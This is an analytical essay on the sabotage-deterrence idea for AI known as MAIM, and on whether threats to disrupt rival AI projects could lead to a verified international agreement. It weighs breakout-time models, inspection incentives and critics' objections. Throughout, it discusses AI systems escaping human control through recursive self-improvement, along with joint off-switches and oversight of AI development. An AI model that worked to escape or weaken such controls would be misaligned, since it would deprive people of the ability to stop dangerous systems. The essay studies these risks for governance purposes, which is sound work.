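# From sabotage deterrence to a verified international AI agreement

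## Threats of sabotage and the agreement that might replace them

In a sabotage-deterrence regime, states hold back dangerous AI development because rivals threaten to disrupt it. The best-known account of such a regime is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang put forward in *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research nonprofit. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI.

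The argument for sabotage threats concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that had it alone might invent weapons faster than its rivals could counter them, and perhaps find a way to get around their nuclear forces. A state that built it and then lost control of it would endanger those rivals just as much. According to the argument, the rivals won't wait to see which happens. They will spy on the project and sabotage it if it worries them enough. A government that expects this will hesitate to race to build superintelligence.

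Above all, the three want to deter an intelligence recursion, which is fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems build their successors. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human pace. Even if this sped up the field only tenfold, a decade of progress would fit into a year. They propose making the recursion a red line, an activity that a state says or hints it will act to stop.

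Unlike a standoff based on threats of sabotage, a verified agreement is a negotiated limit on AI development with agreed ways for the parties to check compliance. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the standoff gives states a reason to accept such checks, while their critics think threats of sabotage are a poor basis for agreement. Either way, someone has to explain how states would get from threats to an agreement.

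### A forecast and a proposal

No government appears to have declared sabotage deterrence as its policy. MAIM is both a forecast of what great powers will do and a proposal for what they should do, and the two are easy to confuse because the original paper defends both.

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by Delaney, separates the forecast that MAIM will occur from the proposal to adopt it. For simplicity, Delaney treats the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur, and the forecast then depends on three conditions. China must expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone builds superintelligence, which he estimates at about 70%. Given that, China must mount attacks that delay American AI development by at least six months (60%). Given both, Washington must back down rather than risk a world war (60%). Together these give a probability of about 25%. The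 estimates are one analyst's guesses, but they make MAIM much less certain than the phrase "MAIM is the default" suggests. The proposal needs a separate argument, since someone could find the forecast likely and still regret it, for instance if they rate the danger of nuclear war very high.

President Trump's slogan of September 2026, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", is close to the opposite of accepting mutual vulnerability. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes the slogan and also judges that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Talk of sabotage comes from outside government. When *Superintelligence Strategy* appeared, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund published a statement that policymakers "must put this strategy into action", which implies that it was not yet policy.

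The idea has since spread. In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published a report on artificial general intelligence (AGI) by Jacob Stokes, a former White House official. AGI is AI that handles most cognitive tasks at least as well as competent humans. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes Stokes on the options against a rival in the lead, which include infiltration, cyberattack and, most dangerously, missiles and bombs. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times responded angrily in *Military strikes on China’s data centers?*, but warned only that such ideas "could later pass" into official policy.

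States don't announce sabotage programmes, so public evidence reveals little about secret preparations. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that intelligence agencies and cyber commands need little excuse to spy on a rival's AI projects and prepare attacks on them, which seems right. But a threat can deter a rival only if the rival knows about it, so preparations kept secret do little to deter.

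### Why AI projects look easy to disrupt

The argument that advanced AI projects are vulnerable to sabotage starts with their size. Training the most advanced models takes many thousands of specialised chips, usually housed in enormous buildings that use a lot of power and give off a lot of heat. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), another Washington think tank, estimates that the largest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters this year. Satellites can find these sites, and above-ground data centres have no defence against hypersonic missiles. TechRadar mentions Iranian missile strikes on Amazon data centres that have already knocked some American military systems offline.

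A state could try to harden its facilities against spying, cyberattack or physical attack. Hendrycks and colleagues think this would go badly. Building underground takes three to five times as long as ordinary construction, total costs reach several hundred billion dollars, and cooling is an engineering problem of its own. The builders could hardly enlarge the cavern if the project later needed ten times as many chips. A rival would also have years to interfere with construction.

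Only a handful of companies can make the best AI chips, and production is centred on Taiwan. Hendrycks and Khoja estimate that powerful states could block the supply for months or years. They also call security at most laboratories "remarkably lax". Training runs are unpredictable even without tampering, so a developer may mistake sabotage for an ordinary disappointing result.

The possible responses form an escalation ladder, ordered from mild to severe. MAIM's ladder starts with espionage, followed by covert sabotage, open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, physical strikes, and finally threats against things unrelated to AI. Proponents hope the milder responses will be enough. The precedent usually cited is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment.

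At least for now, though, the United States is more exposed to sabotage than China, because it had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters in May 2025, by the Carnegie Endowment's figures. An American government might reasonably ask why it should preserve this shared vulnerability. Deterrence may not last in any case. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, expect hardware and algorithms to keep improving, which makes a deterrence regime "likely to be temporary".

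### Visibility, sabotage and breakout time

How would anyone know whether such a regime was stable? The clearest answer comes from Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda of about 400 questions from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that considers human extinction the likely result of the present course. "Threat of Sabotage" is one of its four scenarios, and not the one its authors favour. They make stability depend on three variables:

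- visibility, or how well states can see into one another's AI projects;
- the capability to sabotage them;
- breakout time, the time a state would need to reach a forbidden capability after it starts to break the limits.

The rule that connects them is simple. Detection plus response must take less time than breakout:

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{respond}} < t_{\text{breakout}}$$

In a hypothetical example, State A secretly starts an intelligence recursion and needs ten months to reach a system that its rival, State B, could not counter. B's analysts take four months to notice, its leaders take two more to decide, and its cyber forces need another three to do real damage. B succeeds after nine months, one month before A would finish. If A hides its work a little better and detection takes six months, B needs eleven months and is too late, even with the same weapons. Better algorithms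 that cut A's breakout time to five months would also make B too late, even if it noticed at once, because it would still need five months to decide and act. A state that fears it will be late has a reason to strike early on thin evidence, which creates a danger of war.

Nobody knows how long a recursion would take. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections give it months to years to produce superintelligence, but David Abecassis of MIRI has argued that it could finish in days to weeks. If it took only days to weeks, no plausible response would be fast enough, so the red line would have to be set much earlier.

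The variables also conflict with one another. Laboratories need security strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model, yet weak enough for rival governments to look in and interfere. The victim learns from each act of sabotage how to block the next one. Visibility depends on the kind of work that is forbidden, since a huge training run is conspicuous but a modest amount of further training on an existing model could pass unnoticed.

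Barnett and Scher note that states can change all three factors: visibility, breakout time and sabotage capability. States can let each other observe their activities, as the Treaty on Open Skies did by allowing reconnaissance flights over members' territory. They can lengthen breakout time by dismantling data centres, much as the naval powers scrapped ships under the Washington treaty of 1922. If AI systems can already automate research, states might even have to delete them, and proving a deletion looks hard. On sabotage capability, Barnett and Scher ask what a palatable version of "putting bombs under each other's data centers" would be.

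Most of these repairs require the rival's consent. A state can improve its national technical means (its own satellites, signals intelligence and other tools for watching a rival) alone, but without consent it can dismantle the rival's data centres only by attacking them. So trying to stabilise a system of threats already leads to negotiation.

### The contrast with nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM alludes to mutual assured destruction (MAD), but the comparison is slightly misleading. Nuclear deterrence works through the threat of retaliation. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford explains that neither the United States nor China launches a nuclear attack because the victim could very probably respond with a devastating one. The red line is also clear, since a nuclear attack is hard to mistake for anything else.

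*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) puts the retaliation logic into a formula. Let $V$ be the value of winning by a first strike, $\pi$ the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal before he can fire back, $D$ the damage if it doesn't, and $I$ the cost of making the attempt. The strike breaks even when

$$\pi V - (1-\pi)D - I = 0, \quad\text{so}\quad V^* = \frac{I + (1-\pi)D}{\pi}.$$

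With illustrative values of $D = 100$ and $I = 1$, the prize must be worth at least 102 to justify a strike that works half the time, and at least 10,000 to justify one that works one time in a hundred. A secure second strike pushes $\pi$ towards zero, which makes it safe to wait.

In the paper's model of an AGI race, the follower can't safely wait. If the leader builds an AGI that obeys him, the follower is left with almost nothing and can't retaliate; if the leader loses control of it, both are ruined. This assumes that AGI brings total domination, which is a strong assumption. Stokes's CNAS report (2026) argues that the winner would still have to turn the technology into power, and that this might sometimes fail. But rivals only need to believe the assumption to have a reason to act before the project succeeds.

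A sabotage regime therefore works by disrupting dangerous projects before they are complete. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They stress that it needs neither retaliation nor attribution, because a developer who fears sabotage may hold back without knowing who would carry it out. But a plan to disrupt a training run is useless once the dangerous system exists, whereas a nuclear-armed submarine can deter for decades.

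### What the agreement would contain

Hendrycks and colleagues do not want the standoff to last for decades. They name four supports for it: espionage and sabotage, which a state carries out alone, and their joint counterparts, verification and "joint off-switches". In the end state, roughly, the joint measures have replaced the unilateral ones.

An agreement that might replace threats of sabotage would have three parts. First, the parties would agree on limits, perhaps a ban on fully autonomous AI research or a ceiling on the processing power (compute) used in a single training run, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP). Second, they would agree on checks, such as inspections of data centres or reports on where advanced chips are. Third, they would settle beforehand who judges evidence of a violation, how long the accused party has to explain, when a facility must shut down, and what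 the other parties may do if it doesn't.

An unverified pledge sets a limit but includes no way to check compliance or punish violations. Hendrycks and colleagues call a treaty of this kind "toothless", because militaries want the capabilities it forbids and each side would suspect the other of secret work. In a tacit standoff, states have not agreed on a limit, a way to check compliance, or a punishment. The limit is whatever a rival will tolerate, states check on each other by spying, and each state chooses its own punishment, so one government could wreck a data centre that was only running a consumer chatbot.

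States can threaten force to uphold an agreement or as a substitute for one. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) cites a 2023 article in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's founder, called for an international moratorium whose signatories would be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. In that proposal the threat enforces a rule that states have already made, whereas under the barest form of MAIM the threat comes first and states may never write a rule.

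Barnett and Scher call their version of the end state an off switch, meaning the shared technical and legal ability to stop dangerous AI development when states decide to, along with the institutions to run it. They distinguish this from a halt, which is the decision to use the switch. A government that thinks fears of extinction are overblown could still want the switch for use against terrorists or a destabilising rival. Another of their reasons for going beyond deterrence is that even if the United States and China each convinced the other that it would never seek dominance, both might still rush towards superintelligence for the money and lose control of it.

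### The step in between

Their agenda leaves open the question of how nations might move from threatened sabotage to a coordinated off switch. It suggests that measures adopted for sabotage deterrence could also help with the off switch, and that a frightening accident might make nations willing to make the change. It gives "credible non-aggression or benefit sharing" as examples of possible mechanisms. Other proposals add confidence-building.

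Political scientists call it a commitment problem when a bargain that would benefit both sides fails because one of them will later gain by breaking it. Credible commitments address this problem. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on using AI hardware to back up promises, distinguishes two assurances that states might want. The larger is that AI development will leave the balance of power among major states roughly as it is. The smaller allows the balance to shift but protects other states' sovereignty, and their nuclear deterrents in particular. Delaney imagines the United States writing into its models' specifications that they must not help overthrow foreign governments and must block any successor model that lacks the same rule. He doubts that the United States would accept such a tight constraint.

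Under benefit sharing, states that accept limits on AI get access to AI systems, computing power, income or technology. This is meant to offset what they lose by holding back. A country that does not build the most advanced AI may give up economic growth and medicines as well as weapons, and one that is already behind may suspect that the limits exist to keep it there.

A confidence-building measure is a limited step, such as a hotline or advance notice, that reduces misreading between rivals. Barnett and Scher suggest emergency channels and an early ban on putting data centres in bunkers or submarines, before anyone has built one there and has something to defend. Such steps don't commit a state to much, which makes them easier to agree on but also easier to misuse. Delaney lists confidence-building among the policies for people who prefer that the United States race ahead, as a way to persuade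 China that the winner does not plan to crush it.

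## The view that deterrence leads states to accept verification

In a 2025 essay answering critics of MAIM, Hendrycks and Khoja call deterrence "an organic pathway toward cooperation". They mean that living under threat will give governments reasons to want a verified agreement, so nobody has to design a separate route from threats to agreement. They think no state would hurry to let rivals check its AI projects without a strong reason.

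The argument goes roughly as follows, though neither their essay nor *Superintelligence Strategy* sets out the whole of it in order. Governments fear a rival's dominance, so they spy on its AI projects and prepare to disrupt them. Once each side can disrupt the other, neither can safely rush ahead alone. Both still want the income and medicines that AI could bring, and neither wants to lose a data centre to a mistaken attack. Each therefore gains by showing the other what it is doing. Over time this openness develops into formal verification, and any state that breaks the rules faces disruption.

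Hendrycks and his co-authors argue in detail for every step up to the standoff, but they mostly assume that states will then accept inspectors.

### From fear to a standoff

The fear depends on leaders believing that superintelligence could arrive soon. In *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI*, a podcast interview for the American national-security site Lawfare (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks said he was describing where the world might be later. He didn't claim that China's leaders already thought superintelligence could be near. He expected officials to join what Schmidt calls the San Francisco school, the people who think AI could automate much human work this decade. Hendrycks and Khoja add that norms adapt to strategic realities, and that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They are right, but this only shows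 that attitudes can change a lot.

Once leaders take the prospect of superintelligence seriously, they have reason to fear that a rival could use it to undermine their nuclear deterrent. Hendrycks gives the examples of an AI that makes the oceans transparent, so that nuclear submarines can no longer hide, and one that designs a missile defence good enough to weaken retaliation. Promises of good behaviour wouldn't help much. Hendrycks and Khoja write that Russia would take no solace in American assurances that a superintelligence was for peaceful purposes only. Even America's allies would have reason to fear a loss of control over the AI.

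Spying on American AI companies looks easy. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that the United States is "basically an open book" on AI. A single undisclosed flaw in Slack, the workplace messaging service, could let China read internal conversations at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Some of these companies' researchers have family in China, which makes them vulnerable to extortion. He thinks the United States needs to improve its own spying. To disrupt AI projects, he prefers cyberattacks on data centres and the power plants beside them to missile strikes, which he considers unnecessary.

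Hendrycks and Khoja consider whether deterrence would hold back a state determined to race. In their scenario, other states climb the escalation ladder, mainly targeting the riskiest methods, such as a recursion. The racing state may then switch to safer methods. If it hardens its facilities instead, it spends money and effort that it could have put into research. If it also dismisses every demand for transparency and talks, its rivals learn what it intends and can "justifiably consider sober next steps", which presumably means force. Hendrycks and Khoja don't believe that a state expecting all this would bid for dominance whatever the consequences. They offer no evidence for this belief, though it is not unreasonable.

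They concede that a state such as Russia, with a weak AI programme, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. So a stable standoff seems to need states that have AI projects to lose. The United States and China fit that description, but Russia, which has a great many nuclear weapons, may not.

### From the standoff to inspectors

States in a standoff have something to bargain over only if they can obey the limit and still get most of what they want from AI. The proposal is strong on this point because its ban is narrow. Hendrycks expects competition to continue in robotics, chip-making and drones, much as the United States and the Soviet Union stayed rivals while they made agreements. A government could give up the recursion and still get rich. It would then own many expensive data centres doing permitted work and would want its rivals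 to leave them alone.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that states would "likely prefer" mutual visibility and leverage to an all-out race. That comparison seems right, but each government's first choice is probably some version of a third outcome, in which it can see into its rival's projects and the rival can't see into its own.

The two texts give two reasons why a state would accept verification. The first is that a state obeying the limit invites scrutiny to reassure others, so that nobody attacks it by mistake. The second is that other states pressure it to accept. Hendrycks and colleagues write in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the threat of an attack gives a state leverage to demand inspections, so that it need not rely on spies alone when deciding whether to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly expect deterrence to push reluctant states into "stabilizing win-win arrangements".

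Pressuring a state to accept verification doesn't depend on its goodwill, but it requires a stronger threat than deterrence does. Strategists usually think it is harder to force a rival to do something new than to deter it from acting, since a rival that gives way does so in public and may expect further demands. A threat strong enough to prevent a recursion may therefore be too weak to make a state admit inspectors.

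Reassurance is easier to examine with a little algebra. Take a state that is obeying the limit. Let $p_0$ be the chance that a rival relying on spies wrecks one of its data centres by mistake, $p_1$ the same chance once inspectors have visited, $L$ the loss from such an attack, and $C$ the cost of admitting the inspectors, who might carry off trade secrets or a better list of targets. The state gains from inspection only if

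$$(p_0 - p_1)L > C.$$

Suppose a state faces a 5% risk of losing $100 billion, and inspections would cut that risk to 1%. Inspections would then be worth $4 billion to the state, which should refuse them if it expects leaks to cost $6 billion. If the initial risk were 10%, inspections would be worth $9 billion and the state should accept them. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the "organic pathway" argument is right that a more serious threat makes secrecy more expensive. The argument's conclusion depends on all of these quantities, however, and Hendrycks and his co-authors don't estimate any of them.

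If a government thinks its rival wouldn't dare to attack, $p_0$ is close to zero and the government has almost nothing to gain from inspections. Delaney was far from sure that China would mount serious attacks. Anyone who doubts that the threats would deter a race should doubt even more that they would lead states to accept inspections.

A high $C$ can also make an honest government look much like a cheat, because it might keep inspectors out to protect its secrets. Hendrycks and Khoja would treat a state that hardens its facilities and rejects transparency as belligerent. They would sometimes be right, but treating refusal as guilt could lead to the mistaken attack that inspections are supposed to prevent.

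The standoff works only if states can see one another's projects fairly well, but the more they learn by spying, the less they need inspectors. If China can already read the internal messages of American laboratories, it may have little reason to let Americans into its own laboratories in return for similar access. Inspectors would probably still be useful, because spying is better at raising suspicions than at settling them. An analyst who reads a company's messages may learn that its engineers talk about automating their research, but not whether a particular data centre is doing it, which an inspector could find out. Hendrycks and Khoja say only that verification could eventually "supplement" espionage and sabotage.

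A state that wants to reassure a rival has easier options than admitting the rival's inspectors. It can hold talks, announce large training runs in advance, or leave known leaks unfixed. In the interview with Frazier and colleagues, Hendrycks cites the Treaty on Open Skies as a precedent for going further, because he sees it as a case of states giving up secrecy for the sake of stability. But states signed that treaty in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, and flying over a rival's territory is much less intrusive than inspecting its laboratories. According to VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, President Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, which would surely include foreign inspections in California.

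It is an assumption that states wanting to reassure a rival will accept its inspectors. They may well do so, especially after a frightening near miss, but the fear of sabotage doesn't establish this, because it also gives states a reason to hide their AI projects.

The argument is stronger again on enforcement. Hendrycks and Khoja call MAIM's tools the "scaffolding" for enforceable agreements. States in a sabotage-deterrence regime would have spies and cyberweapons in place before they signed an agreement, so the agreement wouldn't have to create its own means of enforcement. The regime's critics reply that the same weapons make an agreement harder to reach, because each side keeps preparing to attack the other during negotiations.

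### The recommended measures

Hendrycks and Khoja say that the simplest forms of MAIM need no new treaty, while the more stable forms include verification and enforcement. They recommend intermediate steps that governments could begin during the standoff.

States would make their escalation ladders clear and tie each threat to a concrete national security interest. A rival that knows the ladder is less likely to mistake a power cut at a data centre for the start of a war. Hendrycks also borrows the idea of "city avoidance" from nuclear planners, who came to prefer military bases to cities as targets. If governments built data centres far from cities, a saboteur could shut down the local power plant without cutting off electricity to millions of people.

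States could use talks to clarify red lines and revise them as the technology changes. Hendrycks and Khoja don't think that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Courts also apply imprecise standards, such as "reasonable". Hendrycks and Khoja admit that "AGI" is too vague a threshold, but states could begin with a rough line and refine it through dialogue. If talks failed, an early and limited act of sabotage would show a rival that it had gone too far.

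This is a good defence of vague threats but a poor basis for inspection, because an inspector can't certify that a laboratory has respected a red line that nobody has defined. MAIM's main red line depends on the words "fully autonomous", and somebody would have to decide how much human involvement a laboratory needs to comply. A person who approves whatever the machines propose presumably shouldn't count. The talks on red lines therefore matter more for verification than the essay implies.

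The oddest recommendation comes from Hendrycks and Khoja, who advise states to avoid hardening that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. Hendrycks went further in the interview with Frazier and colleagues, saying he doesn't want American AI companies to attempt security good enough to keep out a superpower. He argues that this would take many years and that companies might have to dismiss their Chinese employees or put everyone through security clearance, which would ruin their competitiveness. He also thinks it would make the standoff less stable, because each side could see less of what the other was doing. His reasoning is consistent, but he is in effect asking the US government to leave its most valuable companies open to Chinese intelligence before China has offered anything in return, and it is hard to picture a president defending that in public.

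Location checks on AI chips should be easier to agree on. Hendrycks wants governments to track the chips, chiefly to keep them from terrorists, and the United States and China already share that interest. They could therefore start tracking chips even if neither feared sabotage, and later use the same records to look for undeclared data centres. Verification would then have begun because both states wanted to keep chips from terrorists, not because of deterrence.

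The most ambitious measure is AI-assisted inspection of data centres. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, an on-site AI system would examine a facility's code and commands and report little more than whether the facility had followed the rules. This is meant to lower $C$, since such a system should leak less information than a human inspector, who could remember other details. Hendrycks and colleagues call the idea speculative. Six months later, Hendrycks and Khoja described the follow-up work as early but promising.

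They don't say in what order states should take these steps or which state should go first. The order matters because a government that leaves its laboratories open today would be relying on a rival to accept inspections years from now.

### How the standoff ends

Hendrycks and Khoja expect to need MAIM only "for some years". In the Conclusion of *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang look beyond that period. They think that states will eventually build superintelligence under joint supervision, rather than ban it permanently.

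On this view, deterrence leads to verification through prosperity. States that deter reckless projects, keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and compete in safer ways could become much richer as AI spreads through the economy and raises living standards. Leaders whose states are growing rich from AI see more to gain from trade with one another, and détente may follow. States could then proceed slowly with an intelligence recursion under multilateral supervision, with a low tolerance for risk and a negotiated sharing of the benefits.

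During the standoff, the red line forbids any recursion, but by the end it forbids only a recursion that one state runs alone or too fast. Inspectors at first confirm that no recursion is happening. Later they oversee a dangerous recursion while it runs, and they need the power to stop it. The paper's joint off-switches would presumably give them that power.

The Conclusion promises each state unspecified gains and a negotiated share of the benefits from superintelligence. It doesn't say how large the shares would be, whether they would consist of money, technology or access to the system itself, or whether a state that contributed nothing would get one. It also doesn't say who would supervise the project or whether a single state could veto it. Hendrycks was even less specific in the interview with Frazier and colleagues, where he said that states would block superintelligence unless it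 came with "clear benefit sharing or something more multilateral". He added that this would be "much later on".

The Conclusion attributes détente to growing wealth but gives little reason to think that wealth will produce it. Rich countries can afford larger armies as well as more trade. The hopeful outcome also depends on inspections working before the supervised recursion begins, which is the step that Hendrycks and his co-authors have argued for least.

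### Wang's essay of November 2026

On 22 November 2026 Wang, by then Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay on X called "Superintelligence is Arriving". A mathematician at Anthropic had just claimed a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about prime numbers, with the help of the company's AI system Claude. Raj (2026) reports in *Superintelligence is arriving* that Wang reasoned that AI research is much less demanding than that proof, so AI systems will be clever enough to automate all of it. He also expects them to speed up weapons research. If he is right, the recursion that he and his co-authors wanted to deter in 2025 is close.

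Wang also doubts that people could control it. Giella (2026), in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, quotes him as finding it "hard to imagine" that humanity could keep control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement". This doesn't rule out the slow, supervised recursion of the 2025 paper. But Wang finds it equally hard to imagine people controlling a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than they are in every field. That view is hard to reconcile with the paper's ending, in which states build superintelligence and share what it produces, unless they stop well short of such a system.

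Wang's essay doesn't appear to change his position on sabotage or inspection, because he seems not to have discussed either. Deterrence, treaties and verification don't appear in the point-by-point summary in The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* or in the long quotations in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. Wang was addressing the AI industry. He criticised its "lazy thinking" that superintelligence is inevitable and safety is the only problem left, and asked the whole industry to leave its "default path".

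He wrote in a second post the next day that "leaders and leadership matter more than ever" (reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang*, 2026). His examples were Meta's delay of its Muse model and its part in the "SI Accords", which he says all of Meta's peers have signed. He also cited a call by Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, for every laboratory to devote the "vast majority" of its compute to customers rather than to recursive self-improvement. The post does not explain how anyone would check this.

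Hendrycks had told Frazier and colleagues almost the opposite in 2025. He said that competitive pressure largely determines what AI companies do, that their leaders' personalities make little difference, and that people who want safer AI should press their governments instead. At least one politician seems to have read Wang's essay as a reason for government action. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, reposted it and, VOA reports, called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

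## The view that sabotage threats are a poor base for agreement

MAIM's critics mostly accept that a rival's progress towards superintelligence would alarm a government. But they doubt that threats of sabotage would hold the rival back, and some think the threats would make an agreement harder to reach. Critics published their objections from March 2025 onwards, Hendrycks and Khoja answered several of them in September, and Delaney reviewed the exchange in December.

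People on both sides tend to treat three separate claims as one: that states will want to sabotage a rival's AI project, that they can do it well enough to matter, and that the result will be stable. Delaney's estimate of about 25% covers only the first two, along with Washington's willingness to back down. He gives no figure for stability, but if its chance were 50%, the chance that a standoff forms and lasts would be about one in eight.

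Delaney thinks stability depends mainly on verification, because a state that can't tell whether its rival is complying will be tempted to cheat first. This is a problem for the deterrence view of how states reach an agreement. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the standoff to lead states to verification, but if Delaney is right, it needs verification to survive. Both views could be right if the standoff, though unstable, lasted through its early years without any checks, until states agreed on a few simple ones that stabilized it.

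The review also contains a good argument for the deterrence view. A Chinese government frightened enough to attack American data centres would probably also accept limits on its own AI in exchange for an American slowdown. Washington could attribute the slowdown to its own safety worries and so avoid publicly giving in. If China attacked while racing ahead itself, Delaney expects the United States would escalate rather than slow down.

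### Whether leaders would act in time

In their article, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that leaders would be sure enough of the danger to risk a war over it. Governments currently regard training an AI model as normal business and firing missiles at a data centre as unthinkable, and MAIM requires both views to change. Delaney's review adds that influential people in China are more sceptical than Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. If the sceptics are wrong, China could be working on some other design when the United States builds superintelligence.

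Hendrycks and Khoja reply that many analysts in the American security establishment already understand the stakes, and that Chinese analysts are presumably just as alert. This is probably true, but the analysts don't decide whether to start a war. One reader who commented on Delaney's review imagined elderly party officials whose technology executives could always assure them that China was only a little behind. Another saw a 90% chance that China would worry enough to sabotage American AI, partly because AI that helps hackers or makes pathogens would frighten Beijing well before any recursive self-improvement.

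A government that doesn't see the danger won't negotiate about it either, so this objection applies to treaties as well as to MAIM. If governments recognise the danger late, sabotage might even have the advantage, since a state can prepare a cyberattack faster than it can negotiate an inspection system.

Leaders who do see the danger may still be afraid to act. The 2018 American Nuclear Posture Review declared that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and Wildeford and Delaney point out that China would have to consider this before attacking an American AI project. Hendrycks and Khoja use much the same threat as evidence that vague red lines can deter. They are right about that, but the threat deters cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and MAIM's escalation ladder includes attacks on the power supply of data centres. The more effective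 the American threat is, the less credible that part of the ladder becomes. Missiles would be even riskier because, as Delaney notes, China seems unable to launch a long-range missile strike that the United States would know was not nuclear.

Wildeford and Delaney also object that states may not know who sabotaged them, whereas the victim of a nuclear attack would know who attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence by sabotage doesn't need attribution. That seems right, but it is less reassuring for anyone negotiating an agreement. If a Chinese data centre failed halfway through the talks, China would want to know whether the United States was responsible. A third state that disliked the agreement could also sabotage both parties and let them blame each other.

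### What spies can miss

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Arnold (2025), a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, describes two mistakes that could ruin a sabotage-deterrence regime. China might stockpile advanced chips for a nationwide cloud service, and American officials might mistake this for a rush to build superintelligence and carry out their sabotage plans. Or American spies might miss a new model architecture until it was too late. Arnold doubts that either government would distinguish dangerous projects from harmless ones both accurately and quickly.

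His main complaint is that MAIM relies too much on watching compute, chips and data centres. Progress also comes from better algorithms, new architectures and more efficient use of data, which satellites can't photograph. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, built for considerably less than American companies spend on comparable work. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point makes a similar point using the first Soviet atomic test in 1949. American and British aircraft detected that test by catching radioactive particles on paper filters, but nobody has an equivalent way to detect a recursion. Even with the evidence from the filters, some senior Americans refused to believe the test had happened.

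The number of places to watch adds to the difficulty. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on advanced models, some spread over several sites. He thinks China can monitor its rival more easily for now, because Chinese companies are much harder to infiltrate than American ones. Chinese companies often release their models openly, which helps American observers, but these releases don't reveal work still in progress.

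Uncertainty of this kind could make each side want to strike first. A government that suspects its rival is close to a breakthrough can wait for better information and risk losing everything, or attack and risk starting an unnecessary war. It also knows that its rival is making the same calculation.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely. They deny that MAIM is to blame, since rivals racing to superintelligence would be frightened and poorly informed about each other under any strategy. They propose escalation ladders, talks and transparency as remedies. They are right that the problem would exist without MAIM, since abandoning it wouldn't help the CIA understand a Chinese laboratory. But their remedies mostly require the rival's cooperation, and they don't address the concealment that the threats themselves cause.

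Arnold wants to fix MAIM by having states monitor algorithms, talent and energy as well as hardware. His list would be just as useful to treaty drafters, because inspectors who only counted chips could miss a developer that, like DeepSeek, built a strong model with relatively few of them.

### Whether being sabotaged is worse than stopping

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), of the American policy research organisation RAND, ask in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* why a threat of sabotage should deter anyone. A state loses its programme whether it gives in to the threat or ignores it and suffers the attack, so it may as well carry on and hope that the attack fails.

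A small model shows how much this depends on what the state is asked to give up. Let $V$ be the value of reaching superintelligence first, $q$ the chance that sabotage stops the project, $S$ any further damage the saboteurs do, and $B$ the value of the AI work that a complying state may continue, which it would lose if it raced and failed. Racing pays if

$$(1-q)V - qS > B.$$

Suppose $V$ is 100 and sabotage works 80% of the time. If complying means losing everything ($B = 0$) and the saboteurs only wreck the project ($S = 0$), racing is worth 20 and complying is worth nothing, so the state races. This is Rehman and colleagues' objection, and on those assumptions it holds for any sabotage that might fail. To deter the state, its rivals would have to threaten more than 25 in further damage. But if the state could keep permitted AI work worth 30, it would do better to comply even without the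 extra threat.

The numbers are invented, but they suggest that the objection is weaker against MAIM's narrow ban than against a demand to halt all advanced AI, because a state that gives up only the recursion keeps a great deal. The value of $B$ also depends on what the state believes about its rival. If it suspects that the rival is secretly continuing, compliance may be worth nothing or less, and racing looks attractive again. Verification would therefore make the threat more effective. This supports the case for inspections, but states need the threat to work before inspections are in place.

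Sabotage may not work 80% of the time. MIRI's David Abecassis distinguishes deterrence by denial, which makes a project likely to fail, from deterrence by punishment, which makes the state regret trying. In the model, denial raises $q$ and punishment raises $S$. He thinks sabotage would only delay a determined state. Engineers track a training run closely, and if someone corrupts it, they can go back to an earlier copy. Even Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have. He therefore expects that states would have to threaten punishment, including attacks on things unrelated to AI, which is much more dangerous.

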